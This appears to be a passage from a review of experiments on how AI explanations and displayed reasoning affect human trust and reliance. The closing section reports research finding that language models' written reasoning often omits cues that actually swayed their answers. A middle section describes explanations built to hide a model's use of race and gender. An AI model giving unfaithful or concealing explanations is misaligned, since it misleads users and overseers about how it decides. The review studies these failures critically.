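Transparency can also make people use good advice less. In *Keep It Mystic?*, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues gave participants in a laboratory forecasting task advice from a simple but optimal algorithm, and told only some of them how it worked. Those who were told understood the algorithm better, but they valued its advice less, used it less and made worse forecasts.

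The likely reason is that people expect good advice to come from a sophisticated method. Someone who learns that a sales forecast is just an average of past sales may think they could do better themselves. In follow-up experiments, reported in *The risk of algorithm transparency* (2022), the same researchers gave participants identical advice from algorithms that differed in complexity and in how much participants could see of them. The effect of transparency depended on whether participants thought the algorithm's complexity suited the task. According to the researchers, people use advice much less if they think the algorithm is too simple, but beyond a certain point extra complexity makes little difference.

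Here the explanation exposed no flaw, and participants apparently rejected a good algorithm because it was easy to understand. The same could happen to the readable models that Rudin recommends. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly suggest that their participants may have thought the two-feature model crude because it ignored six other facts they could see about each apartment. But participants followed it no less than they followed the black box. They had already compared its predictions with real prices, which may have reassured them that a simple method could work.

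### Larger effects on trust ratings

Some recent studies report clearer increases in trust, but they rely on ratings. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested whether written explanations help people who already have a visual one. It showed 128 people seven scenarios, such as a credit-risk model and a system that inspects circuit boards, each with a chart or heat map of the kind XAI methods produce. Participants rated each scenario twice, once with the visualisation alone and once with an added explanation of it written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The study has no output-only condition, so it measures what the text added to an existing explanation.

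The text raised average trust in the model's prediction from 3.76 to 4.01 on a five-point scale, measured by agreement with a single statement. The standardised effect was 0.39. This is the average change divided by the spread of individual changes, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.23 from the apartment experiment. The two gains are almost identical in raw points. The average rating rose in all seven scenarios, and it rose more among people who used XAI tools less often. An earlier run with 63 people and an older language model gave a similar result.

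People also rated their understanding 0.35 points higher with the text, and those whose sense of understanding rose most tended to raise their trust most. Once Truss and colleagues accounted for this rise in perceived understanding, the text had almost no separate effect on trust. Both measures were self-reported, however, and the researchers acknowledge that an illusion of understanding could produce the same pattern. Participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with the added text, a difference that could be due to chance. They may have skimmed the text, or it may have saved them time working out the chart.

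The researchers had also told GPT-5.6 Sol to mention improvements in accuracy where it could, so the text did more than describe how each model worked. In the circuit-board scenario, which had one of the largest gains in trust, the text stated that heat maps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That figure might well increase a reader's trust even if they learned nothing about the system's logic. Truss and colleagues did not measure reliance or compare right predictions with wrong ones, so the result does not show whether the extra trust was deserved.

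*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) compared several kinds of explanation in a loan-approval game. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 with no explanation, 3.51 with a list of the most important features, 3.87 with a more detailed explanation and 4.22 with an interactive one. The interactive version let people question the system and explore what would have changed the decision, such as a higher income.

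The increase is large, but the study had only 15 participants across the four conditions. With about four people in each group, a 95% interval around the difference between no explanation and the interactive version would run from roughly 0.1 to 2.4 points. Each person used one AI that was about 90% accurate and another that was about 65% accurate, which is useful for studying calibration. Sunny reports that people accepted the less accurate AI more readily when they could interpret or challenge its reasoning, and suggests that they saw the process as fairer. Even if they did, the explanations made them more accepting of an AI that was wrong about a third of the time.

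A much larger study looked at people affected by a decision rather than people making one. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with help from AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received none. According to ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, explanations raised confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and emotional trust from 2.72 to 3.60.

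| Study | Comparison | Rise in average trust rating | Share of the scale's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, New York prices | Visible two-feature model against hidden eight-feature model | 0.25 (1 to 5) | 6% |
| Truss and colleagues | Visualisation with text against visualisation alone | 0.26 (1 to 5) | 6% |
| Dublin court study, reliability | Explanation against none | 1.40 (1 to 7) | 23% |
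| Dublin court study, emotional trust | Explanation against none | 0.88 (1 to 7) | 15% |
| Sunny | Interactive explanation against none | 1.24 (1 to 5) | 31% |

The effect in the court study may have been large partly because participants had little else to judge the AI by. In the apartment experiment, people had compared ten of the model's predictions with real prices before they rated it.

The court study also suggests that explanations can raise trust by making people feel respected, rather than by helping them understand. The researchers found that feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. If respect was the main reason, a courteous explanation with little content might have worked nearly as well. The researchers could have tested this by giving such an explanation to a fourth group.

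Explanations also reduced people's intention to appeal, from 5.26 out of 7 to 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked and 4.33 with an explanation of its recommendation. This is good for the losing party only if the ruling was sound. The experiment did not vary the soundness of the ruling, so it cannot show whether participants had good reason to accept it or relied too much on the AI. All the participants also imagined losing, which may have affected their trust. In an online experiment with 929 people that Pfeuffer reports, whether the AI's decision favoured the person was the strongest single predictor of trust, ahead of how transparent the system was.

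### Stakes, feedback and time

The larger experiments assigned participants at random, so they can show the effects of an explanation, but mainly on people who are using a system for the first time and have little to lose.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid participants in their first two experiments the same $2.50 however good their estimates were. This left participants hardly vulnerable to the model's mistakes, so their ratings may not capture trust in Lee and See's sense. Bansal and colleagues paid five cents for each correct review, plus a bonus of up to a dollar that nobody could earn by following the AI every time. This gave people a reason to look for its mistakes, though a far weaker one than a doctor or a loan applicant has. In the Truss and court studies, participants only gave ratings, so their answers had no consequences for them.

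People also spent only about 17 seconds on each beer or book review, and the whole session took 13 minutes on average. This pace may encourage skimming rather than careful checking, so the results may not carry over to someone who has an hour to decide on a mortgage. Bansal and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to experts making high-stakes decisions, such as medical diagnoses.

The experiments differ most in what participants could learn about how accurate the system was. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and some participants used it to decide how far to rely on the AI. One participant working on book reviews stopped taking the AI's advice after it gave two wrong answers, while another, working on beer reviews, began following it every time after making several mistakes alone. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put the unusual apartments last in their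 first three experiments, because people tend to trust a model less once they have seen it fail. This order made the test of error detection cleaner, but participants never had to decide how far to rely on the model after a serious mistake. Someone who uses a system for months will see many such mistakes, and experiments this short cannot show whether an early rise in trust would last after them.

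## Experiments that vary how much is explained

A partial explanation can raise trust as much as a full one, and in some experiments it has raised trust more. Most of these experiments are small, and their shorter explanations omit anything from details that few users would miss to the one fact that would have made users reject the system.

### Kizilcec's peer-grading experiment

The best-known study of this question grew out of an incident in a university class. Students were upset because each teaching assistant had graded different students, and some graded more harshly than others. The instructor calmed them by promising a statistical adjustment to make the grades fair, but they were upset again when the instructor announced both the original and the adjusted grades.

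Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, tested whether the same thing would happen in an online course. Students there graded each other's essays, and an algorithm corrected for harsh, lenient or inaccurate graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 students to receive their grade with one of three messages:

- The low-transparency message was a single sentence stating that the grade came from their peers.
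- The medium message added that the algorithm had adjusted the grade for the peers' bias and accuracy, and briefly described the statistical method.
- The high message added the individual grades from each peer and showed how the algorithm had turned them into the final grade.

The students had also graded their own essays. Kizilcec counted them as disappointed if the grade they gave themselves was more than two points above the one they received. The students then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and how accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged these four ratings to get a trust score from 0 to 6.

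| Message | Disappointed students | Students who got about what they expected |
|---|---|---|
| Low transparency | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Medium transparency | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| High transparency | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed students trusted the system as much as the others did when they saw the medium message, but again trusted it less when they saw the high message. Transparency had no significant effect on trust on average, so a study that ignored students' expectations would have missed this difference.

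Kizilcec offers two possible reasons for the drop at the highest level. The extra information may have confused students, who rated their understanding lower with the high message than with the medium one. Or the individual grades may have drawn their attention away from the fairness of the procedure and back to the disappointing result. However, confusion would lower the trust score even if students had just as much confidence in their grades, because understanding was one of the four ratings in the score.

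Kizilcec describes the result as initial evidence for a bell-shaped relation between transparency and trust. But the high message included individual grades, a different kind of information from that in the medium message, and a longer account of the algorithm without those grades might not have reduced trust. The samples were also small, with 30 to 39 students per message before the split by expectation. The gap closed at the medium level partly because the satisfied students' scores were lower there, although Kizilcec found no reliable effect of transparency on that group.

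Later work fits the idea that explanations matter mainly to people who are surprised. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants spent much less time on the AI's suggestion and its explanation when the suggestion confirmed their first choice. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026), a randomised trial, found a more limited benefit than Kizilcec did. Students who received more information about the grader thought it more accurate but were no more willing to use it for homework or exams.

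### Sound explanations and complete ones

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, distinguish between how sound an explanation is and how complete it is. An explanation is sound to the extent that its contents are true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system. In the lesion example, the explanation that left out the ruler was sound but incomplete, and the one that oversimplified the effect of width was less sound.

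The researchers built a music recommender that found people with similar tastes and used 100 decision trees to choose songs. They gave 17 people up to eight recommendations each, with explanations on paper. The fullest version showed a sample of the real trees, all 15 similar listeners and an overview of the process. A less sound version kept the overview and the listeners but replaced the trees with a much simpler model that used a single feature, such as loudness. A less complete version kept the real trees but showed only five listeners and no overview. A fourth version was in the middle for both soundness and completeness.

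Kulesza and colleagues found that people with the fullest version had three of the four highest scores for understanding the system, and most of them also gave their explanations high trust ratings. The researchers had expected the middle version to work best. People with the complete but unsound version gave the three lowest trust ratings, and one of them could not see why the explanation kept mentioning loudness. That group still found the explanations well worth the effort of reading. People with the sound but incomplete version trusted it more, but they understood the recommender poorly and found the explanations less worthwhile.

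These results seem to conflict with Kizilcec's, but the participants were in different situations. Kulesza's participants sat with a researcher for up to two hours and had to say after every song why they thought the system had chosen it, while Kizilcec's read a message beside a grade. Detail probably helps people who have the time and a reason to study it. The ratings also measured different things. Kulesza and colleagues asked whether the explanations were accurate and complete, but not whether people trusted the recommender. Their study had only four or five people per version, so the differences between versions are suggestive at best.

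Participants were bad at noticing whether an explanation was unsound or incomplete. Their ratings for soundness and completeness differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale, and those given the unsound version rated it slightly more sound than complete. Every participant also assumed at some point that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although a sheet in front of them listed all its inputs.

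### Recent experiments on detail

Newer studies differ on how much detail is best. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), 34 programmers each used three versions of an AI reviewer to decide whether to accept software changes. One version only recommended accepting or rejecting the change, another added review comments, and the most detailed also highlighted the relevant code and explained the comments line by line.

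The programmers trusted the fullest version most, at 3.99 out of 5, but agreed most often with the version that had only comments, in 89.22% of decisions. Trust and agreement were both lowest for the recommendation alone. Gao and colleagues suggest that a fuller explanation might prompt people to question the AI more. However, the two explained versions did not differ significantly after a correction for multiple comparisons, and agreement does not show whether the programmers were following good or bad recommendations.

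Winikoff's *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) found some evidence that people trusted a system more when it gave a shorter explanation, covering only why it chose one action over another, than when it gave a full one. The paper studies software agents that choose actions from explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. In its running example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full answer to "why did you do that?" has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the user asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, two parts are enough: it had its own card, and it preferred to use it. Explanations in general brought no clear benefit, and in some situations a full one was worse than none.

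In other experiments, people gained more from the more informative explanation. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared two kinds of counterfactual. For the lesion program, a point counterfactual might be that the output would have been "benign" at a diameter of 4 mm, and an interval counterfactual that it would have been "benign" at any diameter from 2 to 4 mm. Only interval counterfactuals significantly improved understanding and demonstrated trust compared with no explanation. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people unsure of their own answer were most likely to accept a wrong one when it came with a succinct explanation. But *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) compared brief and extensive displayed reasoning and found no difference in agreement.

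The right amount of explanation may depend on the reader. In the small loan-approval study, Sunny reports that too much text or too many numbers often left participants tired and confused, and that experts valued technical detail more than novices did.

### Format and content in a cancer-risk tool

A longer explanation often also looks different from a shorter one, so an experiment that varies detail may also vary presentation. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tried to separate the two using QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. They tested 94 members of the public and 69 medical students.

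The researchers used two feature attribution methods, SHAP and Occlusion-1. SHAP averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. Occlusion-1, which is simpler, sets one feature to a healthy baseline value and measures how much the predicted risk changes. Participants saw SHAP as a chart and Occlusion-1 as either a chart or text, and rated their trust in each explanation from 0 to 10.

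Both groups trusted the simpler method more overall. Members of the public rated their trust in the SHAP chart at 4.82, the simpler chart at 5.06 and the simpler text at 5.41, and only the text scored significantly higher than SHAP. Among medical students, only the simpler chart scored significantly higher than SHAP. Rago and colleagues conclude that format is often the critical factor, but their results support this better for understanding than for trust. Members of the public felt they understood the text better than the chart with the same content, but trust did not differ significantly between the two in either group.

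The simpler method's explanations can also mislead even when every statement in them is true. For one invented patient with a predicted risk of 31.9%, the explanation listed increases of about 31 points from difficulty swallowing, 29 from age and 22 from indigestion. With smoking and loss of appetite, the increases add up to more than 110 points. Each figure is correct for a change to that feature alone, but the features act together, so adding the figures gives a meaningless total. When participants had to pick the correct description of the percentages from four options, only the medical students judging the simpler method did reliably better than chance.

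### Explanations with no information

If people respond more to the presence of an explanation than to its content, even an uninformative one should raise trust. The idea comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). A researcher approached 120 people at a university copying machine and asked to go first. Some heard only the request, while others also heard either a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an uninformative one ("because I have to make copies").

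| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (the researcher had fewer pages) | 60% agreed | 93% | 94% |
| Large (the researcher had more pages) | 24% | 24% | 42% |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one, but for a large favour it did not help at all. Popular accounts often leave out the result for large favours. The result for small favours is weak evidence, because it compares 9 out of 15 people agreeing with 14 out of 15. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that across both favours the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 11. Folkes's *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication with different wording, did not reproduce the effect. In one of its experiments, people agreed less often when the researcher said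 they didn't want to wait than when the researcher said they felt sick, so people were evidently listening to the reason.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) asked 30 people to use a nutrition app to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones and ten saw placebo explanations, such as a statement that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

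Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, compared with four people in each of the groups given placebo or real explanations. Trust ratings were also higher in both groups that received explanations. Real explanations still had an advantage over placebos on the most direct statement, "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations", where the median was 3 out of 5 without explanations, 4 with placebos and 5 with real explanations.

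With groups of ten, a difference of zero versus four could easily be due to chance. The placebo also had some content, because it included a promise that the mother would "reach the best result" with the recommended meal. Some participants mentioned this promise when they explained their choices, and it may have influenced them more than the word "because" did.

Later results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes one study in which placebo explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier, and another in which they raised trust only when people thought the explanation came from a human. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, participants guessed whether songs had won or lost at Eurovision. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none.

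*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used a stricter placebo. Participants judged the size of a model's errors using feature attributions, and some also received a written explanation, either of the case in front of them or, as the placebo, of a different case. Average confidence was 3.81 without text, 3.95 with the right text and 3.90 with the wrong text. Confidence did not differ significantly between the two texts, and neither improved accuracy, which stayed between 45% and 48%. Truss and colleagues found that added text raised trust, but they had no such control, so some of the effect may have come from having any text at all.

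### Leaving out what would change the user's mind

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built explanations to hide a model's worst feature. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant on bail will flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted it to use previous time in jail and missed court dates, and to ignore race and gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored previous time in jail and missed court dates.

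The researchers also produced three explanations of the model, each a simpler set of rules that matched the model's output in 97% to 99% of cases. In the main experiment, 41 of the students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model's own rules, with race and gender | 9.1% |
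| Explanation with race, gender, jail and missed court dates | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four | 70% |
| Explanation with jail and missed court dates only | 88% |

As in Rudin's COMPAS example, the outputs can match this closely because other facts about a defendant correlate with race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that the match can be perfect. Suppose a model outputs 1 whenever x₂ ≥ 0, where x₂ is a forbidden feature, and an acceptable feature x₁ always has the same value as x₂. The rule "output 1 whenever x₁ ≥ 0" then gives the same output as the model in every case, but people would accept a model that used this rule.

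The experiment had only about ten students per version and no group that saw only the output, so it does not show whether the misleading explanations raised trust compared with no explanation. It does show how much leaving out the model's use of race and gender can matter. The explanation with all four features was also unfaithful, since the model ignored jail and missed court dates, but it revealed the use of race and gender. Students who read it rejected the model about as often as those who saw the real rules.

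Winikoff's short answers also left out most of the agent's reasons, but someone who asked about the staff card didn't need the rest. An omission matters if the user would decide differently knowing what was left out. A doctor doesn't need the exact measurements of a lesion's border, but does need to know that the program responded to a ruler. The omission in Kizilcec's medium message was probably harmless for most students, because earlier research had found that this kind of adjustment made peer grades more accurate. A student with one very unfair grader might still have wanted to see the individual grades before deciding whether to complain.

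One remedy is to let users ask for more explanation. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave the six remaining law students a tool that could show how the model treated defendants of different races or genders, and only one of them trusted the model. These students already had race and gender in mind, because the earlier survey had asked them what the model should ignore. A doctor who had never suspected that the ruler affected a model's output would not know to ask about it.

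## Experiments that show a language model's reasoning

A language model writes text, so it can explain its answers without a separate method. Developers train reasoning models to work through each problem in text before answering. In most experiments, people who saw a model's reasoning or written explanation accepted more of its answers, though not always more of its wrong ones.

### What users see

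The reasoning shown to users is often not the text the model first produced. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary, while DeepSeek R1 users can read the raw text. Users who see only a summary cannot tell what it leaves out.

Chatbots also justify their answers without displaying any reasoning. They usually answer a factual question and then add supporting details. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) points out that such details describe why the answer is correct, which may differ from why the model gave it. If a language model tells a doctor that a lesion has an irregular border, the doctor can't tell from the sentence alone whether the model wrote it as a step before its verdict, as part of a summary,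 or as a justification afterwards.

### Reasoning from an AI that lacks a key fact

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (November 2025), Chen, Gao and Liang tested how 752 people responded to seeing an AI's reasoning. Participants played hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula that gave personality fit the most weight determined who should be hired. Participants first studied ten past hiring decisions. Then, for each new candidate, they made a decision, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision.

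For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had the same facts about each candidate: education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw each candidate's personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have this information. One group saw a spinner with the words "AI is thinking" and then the recommendation alone. The second group also saw a paragraph of reasoning, and the third saw a longer version with three lines of argument.

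| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same facts | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, participant knew more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the extra fact, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

The "trust" in the paper's title means the agreement rate, not an attitude. The researchers asked participants to rate their trust in AI, but only before the task, to check that the three groups were alike. Many participants had probably reached the AI's decision on their own, which would help explain why agreement was near 90% even when they saw no reasoning from the AI.

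When participants and the AI had the same facts, showing the AI's reasoning had a small effect, which for brief reasoning just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). The effect was about four points when participants knew something the AI did not, so reasoning had a larger effect when people had better grounds for overruling the AI. The length of the reasoning made no difference in either case.

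The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Each one is the improvement from the first 20 candidates to the next 20, and Chen, Gao and Liang report that reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the first half, when following the AI was a good idea. That left them less room to improve, so the fall from 18.2 to 15.0 points may overstate how much reasoning harmed decisions in the second half.

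Gemini's raw reasoning was too long to show participants, so the researchers had a language model rewrite it. For the extensive version, they asked for three reasons supporting the final decision, written "as if you are figuring things out in the moment". For the brief version, they asked for a single paragraph ending in an unambiguous decision.

In one example, the AI rejected a candidate with the lowest education score and a middling experience score. The brief text said that the firm had turned down someone with much better education and the same experience. It left out that the firm had hired someone else with that level of education and less experience. The extensive text mentioned this kind of candidate but dismissed the comparison.

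Chen, Gao and Liang thought that a model's self-checks and signs of doubt might help users notice mistakes, but their rewriting of the model's reasoning probably removed much of that doubt. The experiment tested tidy, one-sided reasoning, similar to the shortened text in commercial products, so the results may not hold for raw reasoning.

There seems to be no direct replication, but *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found a similar pattern. Its explanations varied in persuasiveness, and they appeared to increase average reliance on the AI's predictions without meaningfully improving accuracy. Fewer people beat the AI's accuracy when they saw persuasive explanations than when they saw neutral ones or only the prediction.

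Chen, Gao and Liang expect that experts might resist the AI's reasoning because they are confident in their own knowledge, or give in to it if it used their field's jargon. Physicians have rated medical agents that show their steps, but the participants in the experiments in this section were mostly students and paid online workers.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Unlike Chen, Gao and Liang, Kim and colleagues reported agreement separately for right and wrong recommendations, in an experiment with 308 people. The participants answered factual questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had got right. A fictional assistant called Theta gave each participant four right answers and four wrong ones. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither.

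| What came with the answer | Right answers people agreed with | Wrong answers people agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Even without an explanation, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that people's intuition tends to get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. When Theta was wrong, they also raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it for wrong ones, as we would expect if people's trust were calibrated.

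With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, people were correct 44.5% of the time with the answer alone, 47.7% with an explanation and 52.6% with sources. This ranking depends on the assistant's accuracy. If people agreed at the same rates with an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would be correct in about 72% of cases with an explanation and 69% with sources, because accepting right answers would matter more than catching wrong ones. People did better with both an explanation and sources than with an explanation alone, whether the answer was right or wrong.

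Unlike an explanation alone, sources give the user information from outside the model. However, 189 of the 308 participants did not click on a single source, so the links may have worked as a sign of quality for some of them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes earlier work in which citations increased trust even when they supported the answer only weakly. More detailed evidence can lower trust ratings. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches claims in a model's answer to evidence in scholarly papers. Its 26 participants reported less trust in the model than with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly.

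Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers had contradictions, and the researchers did not add them deliberately, so those three answers may have been easier to doubt for other reasons.

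### The same help on two different tasks

Whether an explanation helps people catch an AI's errors seems to depend on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave students two kinds of problem, with 20 people in each group. The AI was right on 60% of the problems. They counted an error as caught if the student rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one.

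In the first task, students worked out the missing panel of a visual pattern. Those who saw a written explanation caught 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer caught 37.5%. The differences across the four kinds of help were just short of statistical significance (p = .055). The two groups may also have faced different mistakes, because the explanations came from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities came from a network built for these puzzles. The gap is therefore weak evidence that probabilities help students catch more errors than explanations do.

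In a smaller study of similar puzzles, 27 students saw the AI's answer first and an explanation or heat map afterwards. The answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation left it at 48.8% but raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

Logic questions from the US law school admission test produced the opposite result. Students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations caught 47.5% of its errors, compared with 27.5% for students who saw only its answers. They also followed 89.2% of its right answers, compared with 62.5%. Their final accuracy was 72.5%, well above the AI's 60%. In this rare case, explanations clearly helped students both reject wrong answers and follow right ones, although students still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

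Bansal and colleagues found that explanations on similar questions made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. Cohen and colleagues reused the arguments Bansal's team wrote, and students who saw them scored only 55.5%. So the quality of the explanation probably matters, as well as the kind of task.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems. A reader can compare an argument directly with the wording of a logic question, but has to translate it into shapes and positions to check it against a visual puzzle. On the logic questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so its probabilities were a poor warning of mistakes. On the puzzles, the network more often spread its probabilities over several answers.

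### Raw reasoning, summaries and justifications

Palod and colleagues compared the kinds of explanation that language models give, using problems that participants could not easily solve themselves. They gave 125 high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight of DeepSeek R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

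| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Justification written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that displayed reasoning and justifications produced after the answer persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures fit this conclusion for the justifications but not for raw reasoning. People who saw raw reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. People shown arguments for and against the answer judged wrong answers most accurately. But each group judged only about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so a seven-point gap between groups could easily be due to chance.

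Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the raw reasoning helpful in 56.5% of cases and the one-sided justification in 83.0%, even though a different model had written the justification after seeing the answer, so it had played no part in producing that answer. Participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they called the raw reasoning helpful and 35.6% when they called it unhelpful. However, they were better at judging whether an answer was right when they called the reasoning unhelpful (66.7% judged correctly, compared with 55.8%).

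### Spotting flaws in the reasoning

People may also prefer a format that makes checking harder. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people answers from GPT-5 in six formats, including a bare answer, plain step-by-step reasoning and a format that sets out a plan before carrying it out (*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*). The planned format was the overall favourite, with 26% of the votes against 22% for plain steps.

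Participants who read the planned format reported an error in 19.2% of cases where the reasoning was sound, compared with 7.7% for plain steps. When the researchers had inserted an error, participants found the faulty step in 57.1% of cases with the planned format and 95.5% with plain steps. Each person judged only one problem in this part of the study, so the false-alarm rates probably come from about five mistakes with the planned format and two with plain steps. The difference in finding inserted errors is larger and better supported.

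Lim and colleagues also asked how much people would rely on each format when making a decision. Average ratings were 3.32 out of 5 for the bare answer, 3.88 for the planned format and 4.04 for plain steps. All the answers in this part were correct, so the extra reliance was deserved. These ratings don't measure whether people would rely as readily on wrong answers laid out in plain steps.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, focused on flawed reasoning. The researchers showed each of 800 people one picture with a short scenario, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's reasoning. They left some of the reasoning intact and damaged the rest in one of three ways.

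| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Average trust rating, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Key step missing | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction added | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail added | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People noticed only 39.4% of the omissions, and this figure probably overstates their ability to detect them, since some people also reported errors in intact reasoning. Trust fell by only 0.37 points when a key step was missing. Omissions were also the most common flaw in unaltered reasoning from six models. A summary shortens reasoning by leaving things out, so it could easily introduce the kind of flaw that readers are worst at noticing.

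Trust ratings correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82). Park and colleagues suggest that people who liked the verdict examined the reasoning less, but noticing an error may also have turned people against the verdict. The evidence on tone is clearer because the researchers assigned tone at random. Confident wording such as "without doubt" made people less likely to report errors but left their trust ratings about the same.

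### Whether displayed reasoning is the internal logic

Readers can judge whether a model's reasoning is sound, but they cannot tell from the text whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Researchers test faithfulness by changing something the model reads or writes and comparing its answers before and after.

One method is to add a misleading cue to the prompt. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, for example by suggesting a wrong answer or reordering the options in a multiple-choice question. The cues influenced the models' answers, but the models' stated reasoning did not reflect this. In the lesion example, if a doctor mentioned that a colleague suspects cancer, the model might switch its answer to "malignant" but cite only the lesion's border as the reason.

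Another method is to alter the reasoning itself. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, inserted mistakes into models' written steps or paraphrased them. If a mistake in a step doesn't change the model's answer, the answer probably did not depend on that step. Models relied heavily on their written steps on some tasks and very little on others. Larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

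A model can pass the second kind of test and fail the first. It might use every step it wrote but leave out the colleague's suspicion. The displayed reasoning would then be part of the process but an incomplete account of it.

In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) tested three reasoning models and found that these models described the cues that influenced them much more reliably than any of the ordinary models did. The tasks were artificial and covered only this one aspect of faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found that reasoning models were generally more faithful, but not entirely faithful. Palod and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) for the same conclusion.

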